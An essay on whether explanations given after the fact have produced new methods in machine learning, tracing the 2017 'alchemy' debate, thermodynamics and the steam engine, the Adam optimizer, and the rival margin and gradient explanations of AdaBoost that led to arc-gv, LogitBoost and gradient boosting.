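# Can theories that explain working methods after the fact generate new methods in machine learning?

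## The question, the dispute of 2017, and how to judge a case

In machine learning, programs get their behaviour from data instead of rules written by a programmer. Many of the field's methods came from trial and error. Someone found that a procedure worked, others copied it, and the reasons came years later, if at all. An after-the-fact explanation is a formal account of why a method works, given after people already know that it does. It is productive if someone then derives a new method or a change to practice from it, so an explanation can be correct but unproductive.

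Machine learning researchers have long disagreed about whether theory of this kind is useful, and the question has practical importance for AI safety. Alignment theory is mathematical or conceptual work, as opposed to experiments on existing models, meant to help make AI systems do what people intend. Its backers hope it will produce usable safety techniques. The closest thing to a track record for such work is what theory has done for machine learning as a whole.

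### The alchemy dispute

The dispute broke out in December 2017 at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, had won its test-of-time award for an older paper, and Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), he credited alchemists with discovering metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines, but said they also believed they could make gold, and that scientists later had to dismantle their theories. Rahimi did not want systems that run healthcare or influence elections to rest on that sort of knowledge. One of his examples was batch normalization, a step inside neural networks that he and Recht admired but did not understand.

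Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the charge was insulting and, worse, wrong. He argued from history that people had telescopes before optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before flight aerodynamics. He thought this happened because theorists left to themselves study simple things and take up complicated ones only once they matter in practice. He also thought Rahimi's attitude did harm. By his account, researchers dropped neural networks for more than ten years, although they worked, because nothing guaranteed that training would converge, and turned to methods they could prove theorems about. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under the street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. LeCun had built such networks himself, so he had a grievance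 as well as an argument. The argument is still serious, because a demand for proofs can steer people away from the better method, and theorists seldom take that into account.

Rahimi answered within hours, and much of the disagreement disappeared. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he agreed that alchemical work speeds the field up and wrote that "math for math's sake won't help". He saw the problem as one of teaching, since experts discuss whole models at once and newcomers see magic. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let people pass on their insights. A few days later, in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) wrote more bluntly that the most important part of rigor was better experiments, controlled like a physicist's, and not more mathematical theory. LeCun liked the idea of simple theorems but doubted that many existed. Synced quotes him as suggesting that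 neural networks might resemble the three-body problem in astronomy, which has no neat general solution.

Rahimi was not asking anyone to prove a theorem before using a method, and LeCun was not against understanding. Neither of them settled whether the theory that followed a working artefact helped anyone build a better one. LeCun's list shows only that the artefact usually comes first.

The Windows on Theory blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* later granted LeCun's point where the aim is practical, but defended starting with the simplest cases, which are easiest to study, when the aim is understanding. At the 2020 CBMM panel *Is the theory of Deep Learning relevant to applications?*, the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio offered electricity as a hopeful precedent, since telegraphs and motors followed Volta's battery of 1800 without a theory, and radio followed Maxwell's equations.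 Lorenzo Rosasco, who works on learning theory, was less hopeful. He recalled that some fifteen years earlier people used methods simple enough to study, and the mathematics was precise enough to inform their design, but he was "not sure" about deep learning theory. In 2026, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* was still arguing that such a theory is on its way.

### What thermodynamics did for the steam engine

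The steam engine is a good test of LeCun's list because historians know a fair amount about what engineers did after the theory was published. Engines had been pumping water out of mines for about a century when the French engineer Sadi Carnot published his book on the motive power of heat in 1824. Carnot argued that there is a limit to the work an engine can get from a given quantity of heat, and that this limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine runs, not on whether the cylinder holds steam, air or alcohol.

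This gave engine builders very little useful advice, and the theory did not improve the engine for a quarter of a century. Carnot recommended letting steam expand over a wide range of temperature without losing heat by conduction, but engineers already knew all that, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Nicolas Leonard Sadi Carnot* (2008). Hardly anyone read the book. Émile Clapeyron recast the theory in calculus in 1834, but neither he nor his fellow engineers saw a practical use for it, according to Technics History's *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023).

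Around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson corrected Carnot's theory, which had treated heat as caloric, a weightless fluid that passes through the engine undiminished. In their version, some of the heat disappears as the steam does work. Macquorn Rankine, who taught engineering at Glasgow, described the effect inside the cylinder in Electric Scotland's *Memoir of John Elder*. Expanding steam loses heat, so part of it turns to water on the cylinder wall. When the exhaust opens, that water boils off and carries heat from the wall to the condenser. The next charge of steam meets a cold wall, and part of it condenses before doing any work. In some trials more steam was wasted this way than drove the piston.

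The cure is a jacket of hot steam around the cylinder. James Watt had invented one decades earlier, but most of his successors had dropped it because the caloric theory implied that expanding steam keeps all its heat and so needs no jacket. Marine engineers then ran tests and found that expanding steam beyond about two and a half times its volume gained them almost nothing. They made this a rule, although the tests were valid only for cylinders without jackets.

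John Elder, a Glasgow engine builder who had studied the new theory, put the jacket back. He combined it with the compound engine, in which steam expands first in a small cylinder and then in a larger one. That design was also old; Jonathan Hornblower had built one in 1781, but it did no better than Watt's engine. Elder and his partner took out their first patent in January 1853, and by 1858 one of their ships burned 2.7 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, compared with about four for the best earlier steamers. Rankine put the saving at 30 to 40 per cent, but he had a stake in the result, since he had promoted the theory and probably advised Elder on the jackets. Technics History gives 25 per cent for one of the ships, the *Valparaiso*, against an equivalent with single cylinders. Some of the gain came from lower friction rather than better use of heat, because Elder also set the cranks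 opposite each other.

LeCun is right about the order of events, and defenders of theory can still point to Elder's coal bills. But the practical benefit took almost thirty years, and at first the theory gave engineers a reason to ignore a false rule and bring back a part that Watt had already invented.

### Training, and the Adam optimizer

Judging cases in machine learning takes some vocabulary. A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training tries to make one number small, the loss, which measures how badly the network does on its examples. The gradient lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way downhill. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $g_t$ for the gradient at step $t$ and $\alpha$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move, then

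$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, g_t .$$

In practice the program computes $g_t$ from a small random batch of examples, which makes the gradient noisy, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent. An optimizer is any rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that someone must choose before training starts. François Chollet, then at Google, complained in a report excerpted by MindBlog (2018) that people adopt pet methods for tuning the learning rate without understanding why one beats another.

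Training error is the network's error on the examples it learned from, and test error is its error on examples it has never seen. Users care about test error. A new method also needs a baseline, the existing method it has to beat, and it is easy to make this comparison unfair by accident. If an inventor spends weeks tuning the new method's hyperparameters and an afternoon tuning the old one's, the baseline is undertuned and the new method will seem better than it is.

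Adam is the baseline in a good many of these comparisons. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, wanted to combine the strengths of two earlier optimizers, AdaGrad and RMSProp, both of which give each weight its own step size. The *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still counts it among the most commonly used. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the gradient's square:

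$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2 .$$

Both averages start at zero, so at first they are too small. Adam divides each by a correction that fades as training goes on, and then takes its step:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

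Kingma and Ba suggest a learning rate of 0.001. They set $\beta_1$ to 0.9 and $\beta_2$ to 0.999, so the second average reflects many more past steps than the first. They set $\epsilon$, which only prevents division by zero, to $10^{-8}$.

At the first step, the average $m_1$ is $0.1\,g_1$, and the correction turns it back into $g_1$. Similarly, $\hat v_1$ is $g_1^2$. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the step is therefore $\alpha$ times $g_1/|g_1|$, which is plus or minus $\alpha$ regardless of the gradient's size. Later on, a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign keeps moving by about $\alpha$ per step. If the sign keeps flipping, $\hat m_t$ shrinks while $\hat v_t$ does not, so the weight slows down. Multiplying every gradient by a constant does not change the steps, because the constant cancels.

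The formulas also explain one of the examples from the award speech. Rahimi and Recht had shown a training run that collapsed after a trivial change in how the software rounded numbers, as evidence of how fragile the field's methods are. A colleague found that the software had rounded $\beta_2$ from 0.999 up to 1. With $\beta_2 = 1$, the average $v_t$ stays at zero and its correction is also zero, so the program divides zero by zero. Rahimi and Recht conceded in their addendum that a software bug, not the algorithm, was at fault, but they stood by two other examples.

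Kingma and Ba gave their baselines a fair test by searching a dense grid of hyperparameters for every optimizer and reporting the best result for each. The ranking depended on the task. On images of handwritten digits, with a model that has no hidden layers, Adam did about as well as gradient descent with momentum (which also averages past gradients), and both beat AdaGrad. On film reviews, where most of the input is zeros, AdaGrad beat momentum by a wide margin and Adam kept up with AdaGrad. Kingma and Ba also gave a convergence theorem, but other researchers later found an error in the proof. Even as stated, the theorem covers only convex losses, roughly those shaped like a single bowl. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the case for using Adam on networks was experimental.

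Even a well-tuned baseline has an advantage over a new method. Rahimi and Recht pointed out that practitioners adjust their networks until gradient descent or Adam can train them, so the networks in use are the ones that suit those optimizers. A new optimizer that lowers training error faster can then give worse test error, because nobody has selected a network to suit it. So a method derived from theory can win because its inventor undertuned the baseline, or lose because the field has spent years fitting everything else to existing methods. Readers can rarely tell which happened from benchmark tables alone.

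### Four outcomes and three checks

An after-the-fact explanation can come to one of four ends, and heat engines supply an example of each.

- Someone derives a new method from it and people adopt the method. Rudolf Diesel studied thermodynamics under Carl von Linde and, according to the encyclopedia entry *Rudolf Diesel*, resolved to build an engine close to Carnot's ideal.
- Practice changes without a new algorithm. People drop a step, choose a hyperparameter differently or bring back something they had abandoned, as Elder did with the steam jacket.
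- Someone derives a new method and it loses to the old one. Rankine promoted the hot-air engine in 1854 on respectable thermodynamic grounds, and it never got beyond occasional low-power use in the home.
- Nothing new follows, which was the fate of Carnot's book until about 1850.

That last outcome is useful, although a limit is not itself a method. Engineers now use Carnot's limit to decide where to spend their effort. According to MIT News, an engine that is 35 per cent efficient is worth more work if the limit is 80 per cent than if the limit is 50 per cent.

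Deciding which outcome a case belongs to takes some care, because people like to tell the history of a method as if theory had led the way. The first thing to check is whether the explanation existed before the new method. A derivation at the front of a paper is weak evidence that it did, because the writer may have found the method by tinkering and worked out the derivation afterwards.

The next question is which step of the new method comes from the explanation. In Elder's engine, thermodynamics explains the jacket but is irrelevant to the cranks. Similarly, one line of an algorithm may follow from a theorem, while somebody added several others because they helped.

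The hardest thing to check is whether people could have found the method without the explanation. One clue is an earlier version that someone found without any theory. Cornish mine engineers had kept Watt's jacket and were saving fuel with it, so shipbuilders could in principle have copied them. Almost none did for decades, which suggests that the theory made a difference even where it was not strictly necessary.

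An explanation can pass all three checks and still be false, because a method derived from it can work even when the explanation is wrong. This happens more often than one might expect. Nicolaus Otto's engine of 1876 was a huge success, which Otto credited to layers of richer and leaner fuel mixture that cushioned the explosion. Technics History's *Twilight of the Steam Age, Part 1* (2024) explains that the engine actually owed its power to compressing the mixture before igniting it. Diesel's engine never attained the Carnot cycle he had aimed for, as Scientific American's *Rudolf Diesel and his Rational Engine* (1969) records, but it went on to power most heavy transport. Carnot himself derived a correct theorem from the false theory that heat is a fluid.

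In machine learning, therefore, beating a well-tuned baseline is good evidence that a method works but rather poor evidence for the theory offered to explain it. To test the theory, one can measure the quantity that supposedly causes the improvement and see whether the method changes it. One can also run an ablation study of the kind Rahimi asks for in the MindBlog excerpt, deleting the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see what each contributes. If the method works just as well without the part that was supposed to matter, the theory does not explain its success.

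## Boosting: two explanations of one algorithm, with opposite results

AdaBoost combines many mediocre classifiers into one good one. In the late 1990s researchers explained its success in two different ways, and each explanation was then used to design new algorithms. One explanation was the margin theory, and the best-known algorithm based on it performed worse than AdaBoost. The other led to gradient boosting, which people still use for much of the data in spreadsheets and databases.

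### AdaBoost and a forecast that failed

AdaBoost came out of theory. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant had asked whether a classifier that is right only slightly more than half the time can always be used to build one that is almost always right. *Boosting* (Bühlmann and Yu, 2009) recounts that Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it can, and that he and Yoav Freund published AdaBoost, the first practical algorithm for doing so, in 1996.

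In its basic form the algorithm handles examples with two possible labels, +1 and −1. It needs a base classifier, usually a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests on the input that ends in a leaf, where the tree gives its answer. A tree with one test and two leaves is a stump. Each of the $m$ training examples has a weight, which starts at $1/m$. In round $t$, AdaBoost does the following:

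1. It trains a base classifier $h_t$ on the weighted examples, so that mistakes on heavy examples cost more.
2. It adds up the weights of the examples that $h_t$ gets wrong. This sum is the weighted error $\varepsilon_t$, and $\gamma_t = 1 - 2\varepsilon_t$ is the edge, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect classifier.
3. It gives $h_t$ a voting weight $\alpha_t = \tfrac12 \ln \frac{1+\gamma_t}{1-\gamma_t}$.
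4. It multiplies the weight of each example by $e^{\alpha_t}$ if $h_t$ got it wrong and by $e^{-\alpha_t}$ if $h_t$ got it right, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.

At the end the classifiers vote, and the prediction is the sign of $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t(x)$.

Suppose the weighted error is 0.2. The edge is then 0.6, and the voting weight is $\tfrac12\ln 4$, or 0.693. Since $e^{0.693}$ is 2, the total weight of the misclassified examples doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, and that of the others halves from 0.8 to 0.4. After rescaling, each group holds half the weight. On the new weights $h_t$ is no better than a coin flip, so the next classifier must differ from it to have an edge.

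Freund and Schapire also proved a limit on how badly the result could do on new data. In the notation of Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, it is

$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{Td}{m}}\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds, $d$ measures how rich the set of possible base classifiers is (its VC dimension), and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The last term grows with $T$. Taken at face value, the bound implies that AdaBoost will soon overfit, meaning that it will fit accidents of the training data and get worse on new examples.

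Boosting mostly did not overfit. *Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) reports results on a letter-recognition dataset, where a single decision tree got 13.8 per cent of the test examples wrong. After five rounds of boosting, the training error was zero and the test error was 8.4 per cent. By round 1000 the test error had fallen to 3.1 per cent, although the combined classifier had more than two million tree nodes. The theory that produced the algorithm had not predicted this continued improvement, which was left to be explained after the fact.

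### The margin explanation

Between round 5 and round 1000 the training error stayed at zero, so some other quantity had to be improving. Schapire and colleagues proposed the margin, which measures how strongly the vote favours the correct label on a training example:

$$\text{margin}(x,y) = \frac{y\sum_t \alpha_t h_t(x)}{\sum_t \alpha_t}.$$

It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the vote is right. If classifiers with 80 per cent of the voting weight are right about an example and the rest are wrong, its margin is 0.6. They proved that for any threshold $\theta$ above zero, with high probability,

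$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \text{share of training margins} \le \theta \;+\; \tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{m\theta^2}}\right).$$

The bound no longer depends on the number of rounds. It is smaller when few training examples have small margins, because one can then choose a large $\theta$ without making the first term much larger.

The proof approximates the full vote with a small committee of $N$ base classifiers, drawn at random with probability proportional to their voting weights and given one vote each. On any given example, the chance that the committee's average vote exceeds the full vote by more than $\theta/2$ is at most $e^{-N\theta^2/8}$, and the same bound applies to falling short by that much. When margins are large, a modest committee therefore reproduces nearly all the decisions of a vote with thousands of members. If there are $|H|$ possible base classifiers, there are at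 most $|H|^N$ such committees, few enough that training error is a decent guide to test error for all of them at once. A huge vote with large margins is close to a simple rule, so its size does little harm to test error.

The measurements fitted this explanation. After five rounds on the letters data, 7.7 per cent of the training examples had margins below 0.5, and after 100 rounds none did. AdaBoost concentrates on the hardest examples, so it keeps raising small margins after the training error reaches zero. Schapire and colleagues admitted that the bound was too loose for numerical predictions, but they hoped the analysis would help people design better voting methods.

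### Arc-gv

The statistician Leo Breiman took them up on it. If large margins are what matters, an algorithm that enlarges them further should beat AdaBoost. His arc-gv changes only the voting weight. Let $\rho_t$ be the smallest margin that the vote so far achieves on any training example. Then

$$\alpha_t = \tfrac12 \ln \frac{1+\gamma_t}{1-\gamma_t} - \tfrac12 \ln \frac{1+\rho_t}{1-\rho_t}.$$

With an edge of 0.6 and a smallest margin of 0.3, the deduction is 0.310, which lowers the voting weight from 0.693 to 0.384. A classifier whose edge equals the current smallest margin gets a voting weight of zero. If the base classifiers are good enough, the smallest margin converges to its largest possible value.

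Breiman also had a theoretical reason to expect arc-gv to succeed. He had proved a bound based on the smallest margin. Gao and Zhou (2010) point out in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting* that this bound shrinks roughly as $(\ln m)/m$ as the number of examples $m$ grows, whereas the 1998 bound shrinks only as the square root of that. When Breiman ran the two algorithms for 100 rounds in 1999, arc-gv got higher margins but also had higher test error in almost every case. He concluded that the margin explanation was in serious doubt.

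Seven years later Schapire, who had his own theory to defend, revisited these experiments with Lev Reyzin. They used decision trees with 16 leaves, as Breiman had, and reported runs of 500 rounds because they saw a clear difference in margins only after that many. The figures are averages over ten random splits of each data set. The task in "ocr 17" is to tell handwritten ones from sevens, and in "ocr 49" to tell fours from nines.

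| Data set | Test error (%), AdaBoost | Test error (%), arc-gv | Smallest margin, AdaBoost | Smallest margin, arc-gv | Tree depth, AdaBoost | Tree depth, arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 | 3.04 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 7.86 | 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46 | 7.69 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 7.23 | 8.89 |
| Ocr 17 | 0.96 | 1.76 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 7.41 | 7.47 |
| Ocr 49 | 2.04 | 2.38 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 6.70 | 7.39 |
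| Splice | 3.18 | 3.45 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 6.67 | 7.12 |

Breiman's finding held up on all five data sets. The large gap on ionosphere amounts to only about one and a half extra mistakes per split, because each test set had just 36 examples. The consistency across data sets is more convincing than the result on any one of them.

Reyzin and Schapire defend the theory with the figures in the last two columns. The 1998 bound also depends on $d$, the richness of the base classifiers. Breiman had tried to hold $d$ constant by fixing the number of leaves, but a tree with 16 leaves can be shallow or deep, and allowing deep trees makes far more trees possible. Arc-gv produced deeper trees, and on every data set its individual trees had a wider gap between training and test error, as one expects of classifiers that overfit more. Its larger margins therefore came with greater complexity, whereas the theory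 predicts an advantage from larger margins only when other things are equal.

This reply is fair, but it does not fit every case. On the ones and sevens, the two algorithms' trees are almost equally deep, and the gap between training and test error is 2.0 points for arc-gv and 1.9 for AdaBoost. Yet arc-gv makes nearly twice as many mistakes, so something besides depth must explain the difference.

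Reyzin and Schapire then repeated the comparison with stumps, which all have the same complexity. AdaBoost still won on four of the five data sets, by small amounts, but arc-gv no longer had better margins overall. Its smallest margin was usually higher than AdaBoost's, at the expense of its other margins. On breast cancer, its average margin was 0.07, compared with 0.27 for AdaBoost. Since the 1998 bound depends on the whole distribution of margins, it no longer gives a reason to expect arc-gv to do better here. They could not run the decisive test because they could not find a base classifier of constant complexity that gave arc-gv higher margins overall.

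Gao and Zhou later proved a bound that uses the same quantities as the 1998 one but is sharper than Breiman's, and another that involves the average margin and its variance. This strengthened the theory on paper, since the best available theorem no longer pointed to the wrong algorithm.

Martinez and Gray (2019), in *On the Insufficiency of the Large Margins Theory*, came closer to running the missing experiment. They kept AdaBoost's trees and changed only the voting weights, using linear programming to raise the margin of every training example as much as possible. On one credit-approval data set, with 500 trees of 16 leaves, every margin rose by at least 0.03, but test error rose from 11.1 to 14.4 per cent. On the ionosphere data, with smaller trees, test error fell from 6.6 to 5.7 per cent.

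The results over 20 data sets were also mixed. With 750 trees of depth two, the higher-margin vote did better on two data sets, AdaBoost did better on four, and the rest were ties. With 1000 trees, the higher-margin vote did better on six and AdaBoost on one, again with the rest tied. These results are not decisive evidence against the margin theory, and the 1000-tree result somewhat supports it. But they do show that higher margins don't guarantee lower error, even when the trees stay the same. The new weights discard most of the trees (the credit example kept 94 of 500), which may lose the benefit of averaging. A defender of the margin theory cannot easily use this to explain the losses, because the theory's bound does not depend on the number of trees.

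Other researchers also derived algorithms from margins. Some of these targeted the average margin, or margins with some tolerance for outliers. In 2009 Bühlmann and Yu reported that several were about as accurate as AdaBoost or slightly better. The margin explanation therefore produced one method that did worse than AdaBoost and several that roughly matched it.

### AdaBoost as the minimization of a loss

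Breiman also contributed to the rival explanation. Bühlmann and Yu credit him with the crucial step of rederiving AdaBoost as gradient descent on a particular loss. In the best-known account, *Additive Logistic Regression*, Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (1998) interpret AdaBoost as a way of fitting an additive model (a sum of simple functions) one term at a time, without adjusting earlier terms.

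Write $F(x)$ for the weighted sum of votes before taking its sign. The loss in question is exponential:

$$J(F) = \sum_i e^{-y_i F(x_i)}.$$

An example on the right side of the boundary contributes little, and one on the wrong side contributes a lot. Now suppose $F$ is fixed and we add one more classifier $h$ with voting weight $\alpha$. The loss becomes $\sum_i w_i\, e^{-\alpha y_i h(x_i)}$, where $w_i = e^{-y_iF(x_i)}$. These $w_i$ are AdaBoost's example weights, up to rescaling, since every earlier round multiplied them by just this kind of factor. Rescale them to sum to 1. The product $y_ih(x_i)$ is 1 when $h$ is right and −1 when it is wrong, so the loss is proportional to

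$$(1-\varepsilon)\,e^{-\alpha} + \varepsilon\, e^{\alpha}.$$

For any positive $\alpha$, the best $h$ is the one with the smallest weighted error $\varepsilon$, which is what AdaBoost asks of its base classifier. Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives $e^{2\alpha} = (1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, or

$$\alpha = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

and this is the voting weight in step 3, with the edge written out. The whole algorithm falls out of a single loss.

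Friedman and colleagues then asked what $F$ would be with unlimited data. If the label at some input is +1 with probability $p$, the expected loss there is $p\,e^{-F} + (1-p)\,e^{F}$, which is lowest at $F = \tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This is half the log-odds, which statisticians had long been estimating with logistic regression. Logistic regression uses a different loss, $\ln(1+e^{-2yF})$, whose expected value is lowest at the same $F$ but which penalizes bad mistakes much less. When $yF$ is −3, the exponential loss is about 20 and the logistic loss about 6. A few mislabelled examples can therefore dominate AdaBoost's training, so replacing the loss seemed the obvious thing to try.

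The result was LogitBoost. It uses Newton's method, which chooses a step from the slope of the loss and its curvature together. Let $p_i$ be the current estimate of the probability that example $i$ has the label +1, and let $y_i^*$ be 1 if it does and 0 if not. Each round fits a tree by weighted least squares to the targets

$$z_i = \frac{y_i^*-p_i}{p_i(1-p_i)}, \qquad\text{with weights}\qquad w_i = p_i(1-p_i),$$

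and adds half of the tree's output to $F$. If $p_i$ is 0.5 and the label is +1, the target is 2. If $p_i$ is 0.1, the target is 10. Targets of that size make the algorithm unstable, so Friedman and colleagues capped them at somewhere between 2 and 4, a range they had found by trial and error. They called such protections "crucial". The step came from a derivation and the cap from tinkering.

They tested LogitBoost on artificial data in which concentric spheres in ten dimensions separate the classes. With stumps and two classes, the original AdaBoost made about twice as many errors as LogitBoost or two other variants they had derived. With eight-leaf trees, most of that advantage disappeared. With stumps and five classes, LogitBoost's error after 800 rounds was 19 per cent, against 32 per cent for the two other variants. They had designed these test problems, which suit stumps unusually well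 because the true boundary is a sum of functions of single inputs. Even so, LogitBoost was a new method that could at least compete with AdaBoost, unlike arc-gv.

### Gradient boosting

Jerome Friedman took the idea much further in a lecture of 1999, published as Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts the weights of a model. Friedman instead treated the predictions themselves as the adjustable numbers, one for each training example. For any loss $L$ with a derivative, the direction in which prediction $i$ should move is

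$$\tilde y_i = -\frac{\partial L(y_i, F(x_i))}{\partial F(x_i)}.$$

These directions are defined only at the training examples, but a model has to predict elsewhere too. So Friedman fit a small tree to the $\tilde y_i$ by least squares. The tree approximates the gradient on the training examples and extends it to new inputs. The algorithm then finds the step size that minimizes the original loss, adds the tree scaled by that step size to $F$, and repeats.

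For squared error, $L = (y-F)^2/2$ and $\tilde y_i = y_i - F(x_i)$, which is the residual, so each tree fits what the earlier ones left over. For absolute error, $L=|y-F|$ and $\tilde y_i$ is only the sign of the residual. Suppose three houses cost 10, 13 and 50 and the model currently predicts 12 for each. With squared error, the next tree fits −2, 1 and 38, so the expensive house dominates. With absolute error, the next tree fits −1, 1 and 1, and the model then adds the median residual in each leaf, so an extreme value has no more influence than any other.

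Friedman tested whether the choice of loss affected accuracy as the derivation implied, using 100 randomly generated target functions. With normal noise, the squared-error version had the lowest error on 73 of them, and the absolute-error version was on average 7.4 per cent worse than the best. With noise that contained extreme outliers, the squared-error version explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in the target, while the absolute-error version did well. A third version, whose loss is squared for small residuals and absolute for large ones, came close to the best in both settings. This is stronger support than a benchmark win, because the derivation implied in advance which version should do better under each kind of noise.

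Shrinkage, which multiplies each step by a small constant, did not come from the derivation of gradient boosting, but Friedman found that it improved accuracy a great deal. In one simulation, the error measure for the squared-error version fell from 0.48 with full steps to 0.32 with steps an eighth of the size, though the smaller steps required about ten times as many trees. Shrinking the finished model by the same factor barely helped, and Friedman called it a "mystery" why shrinking each step worked so well.

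XGBoost, which Tianqi Chen and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, is a direct descendant. For every training example it computes the first derivative $g_i$ of the loss with respect to the prediction and the second derivative $h_i$, and it gives each leaf of a new tree the value

$$-\frac{\sum g_i}{\sum h_i + \lambda},$$

with both sums over the examples in that leaf. Without $\lambda$ this is the Newton step of LogitBoost, and Friedman had already used such a step for the leaves in his classification algorithm. The constant $\lambda$ pulls leaf values towards zero, and a separate penalty discourages extra leaves. Much of XGBoost's popularity also came from engineering, since it was fast on large data sets and coped with missing values. By 2019, Martinez and Gray could write that ensemble methods, the family to which XGBoost belongs, had won most of the top competitions on platforms such as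 Kaggle.

Boosted trees now have serious competitors on tabular data. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on very large numbers of tables, so they can make predictions for a new table with little or no further training. The developers of TabPFN, one such model, reported in January 2025 that it beat tuned boosted trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Benchmarks from the same year still placed boosted trees among the strong methods, and the foundation models did best on the smaller tables. Even if these models eventually overtake boosted trees, gradient boosting has been widely used for more than two decades, which is a long time for a machine learning method.

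### Evidence against the statistical view

The view of boosting as statistical model fitting does not explain why AdaBoost resists overfitting, which is a serious weakness. Freund, Schapire and Breiman all raised this objection when the Stanford paper appeared in a journal in 2000. If AdaBoost is just minimizing a loss over a growing sum of trees, a statistician would expect it to overfit and would want to restrain it.

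In *Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting*, Mease and Wyner (2008) tested the practical advice that came with this view. Their main simulation had 200 training examples with 20 inputs each. The label depended on whether five of those inputs added up to more than 2.5, and they then flipped 10 per cent of the labels at random. They ran each comparison 100 times, with 1000 rounds of boosting each time.

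The true boundary is additive, so the statistical view recommends stumps, but eight-leaf trees did better in 96 of the 100 runs. LogitBoost was supposed to be safer than AdaBoost with noisy labels, but it began to overfit after about 200 rounds and had a worse final result in all but four runs. Shrinkage, which was supposed to prevent overfitting, caused it and made the final result worse in 95 runs.

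In their most telling measurement, the exponential loss of AdaBoost with eight-leaf trees rose throughout on held-out data, while its classification error kept falling. Using that loss to decide when to stop would have meant stopping after one round. After ten rounds, nearly all the probability estimates that Friedman and colleagues had derived were above 0.99 or below 0.01, although every true probability was 0.1 or 0.9. The sign of $F$ was still useful for classification, but its size gave badly wrong probabilities. So minimizing the exponential loss cannot be what makes AdaBoost classify new examples well.

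Mease and Wyner suspected that the later rounds average out one another's errors. In one experiment the labels were random, with one in five examples in the minority class. AdaBoost with 256-leaf trees fitted every training label. Its test error rose at first, but by round 1000 it was back at 20 per cent, the lowest any classifier could achieve. AdaBoost had apparently confined the errors caused by each minority label to a tiny region around that example.

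In one of several replies the journal printed, the optimization specialist Kristin Bennett reran the LogitBoost comparison on the second of Mease and Wyner's simulation models and found that much of the supposed overfitting was a numerical failure. After about 375 rounds, the loss was so small that LogitBoost's fixed Newton step overshot, and test error got worse from there. With a sensible stopping point or a different step size, LogitBoost did as well as AdaBoost or better. This answers one of the experiments well, but Bennett accepted Mease and Wyner's main point that optimization alone gives no information about performance on new data. She added that margins also failed to predict which algorithm would do better in the noise-free simulation.

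Andreas Buja and Werner Stuetzle took Mease and Wyner's side. They thought theories that rely on keeping the base classifier simple were "not incorrect but misleading", because boosting can both correct the crudeness of small trees and reduce the errors of large, unstable ones by averaging. They also noticed that full-sized trees had beaten stumps in all four comparisons in Schapire and colleagues' 1998 tables, so people should have been less surprised. Bickel and Ritov (2008) took the other side in *Response to Mease and Wyner*, subtitled "And Yet It Overfits". Others on that side blamed the peculiarities of the simulated data. Mease and Wyner had partly anticipated this by repeating every experiment on a second model, with broadly the same results. Both models were artificial, with abrupt jumps in the true probabilities, though Mease and Wyner said that a smooth version behaved much the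 same. On real problems the advice seems to have done little harm, since a year later Bühlmann and Yu, who favour the gradient view, still rated LogitBoost slightly above AdaBoost.

### Why the gradient view was productive

The gradient explanation led to more new methods, but not clearly because it was closer to the truth. The margin theory partly explains the overfitting puzzle, which the gradient view mostly leaves out. Some of the advice that people drew from the gradient view also failed when Mease and Wyner tested it.

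A better reason is that the gradient view identifies a component of AdaBoost that can be replaced, the exponential loss. The example weights and the voting weights both follow from this loss, so each replacement yields a complete algorithm. The margin theory identifies no such component, only a quantity that should be large and that AdaBoost was already making large.

It also matters that one explanation rests on an exact result and the other on a bound. AdaBoost minimizes exponential loss exactly, round by round, so a derivation can start from that fact without approximation. The margin bound is only an upper limit on test error, and Breiman remarked that such bounds exceed one in practice, which is higher than any error rate can be. Lowering such a bound need not lower the error. Arc-gv raised the minimum margin, which improved one term of the bound, but the trees got deeper or the other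 margins shrank.

Arc-gv also had a harder task than gradient boosting, because it had to beat AdaBoost at classification, where AdaBoost was already excellent. Gradient boosting could succeed on problems AdaBoost did not address, such as predicting prices or handling data full of outliers. The baselines there were weaker, and a method could be useful without settling the overfitting question. Researchers arrived at Muon, a much later optimizer for neural networks, in a similar way, by reinterpreting older optimizers as steepest descent and changing how they measured the size of a step.

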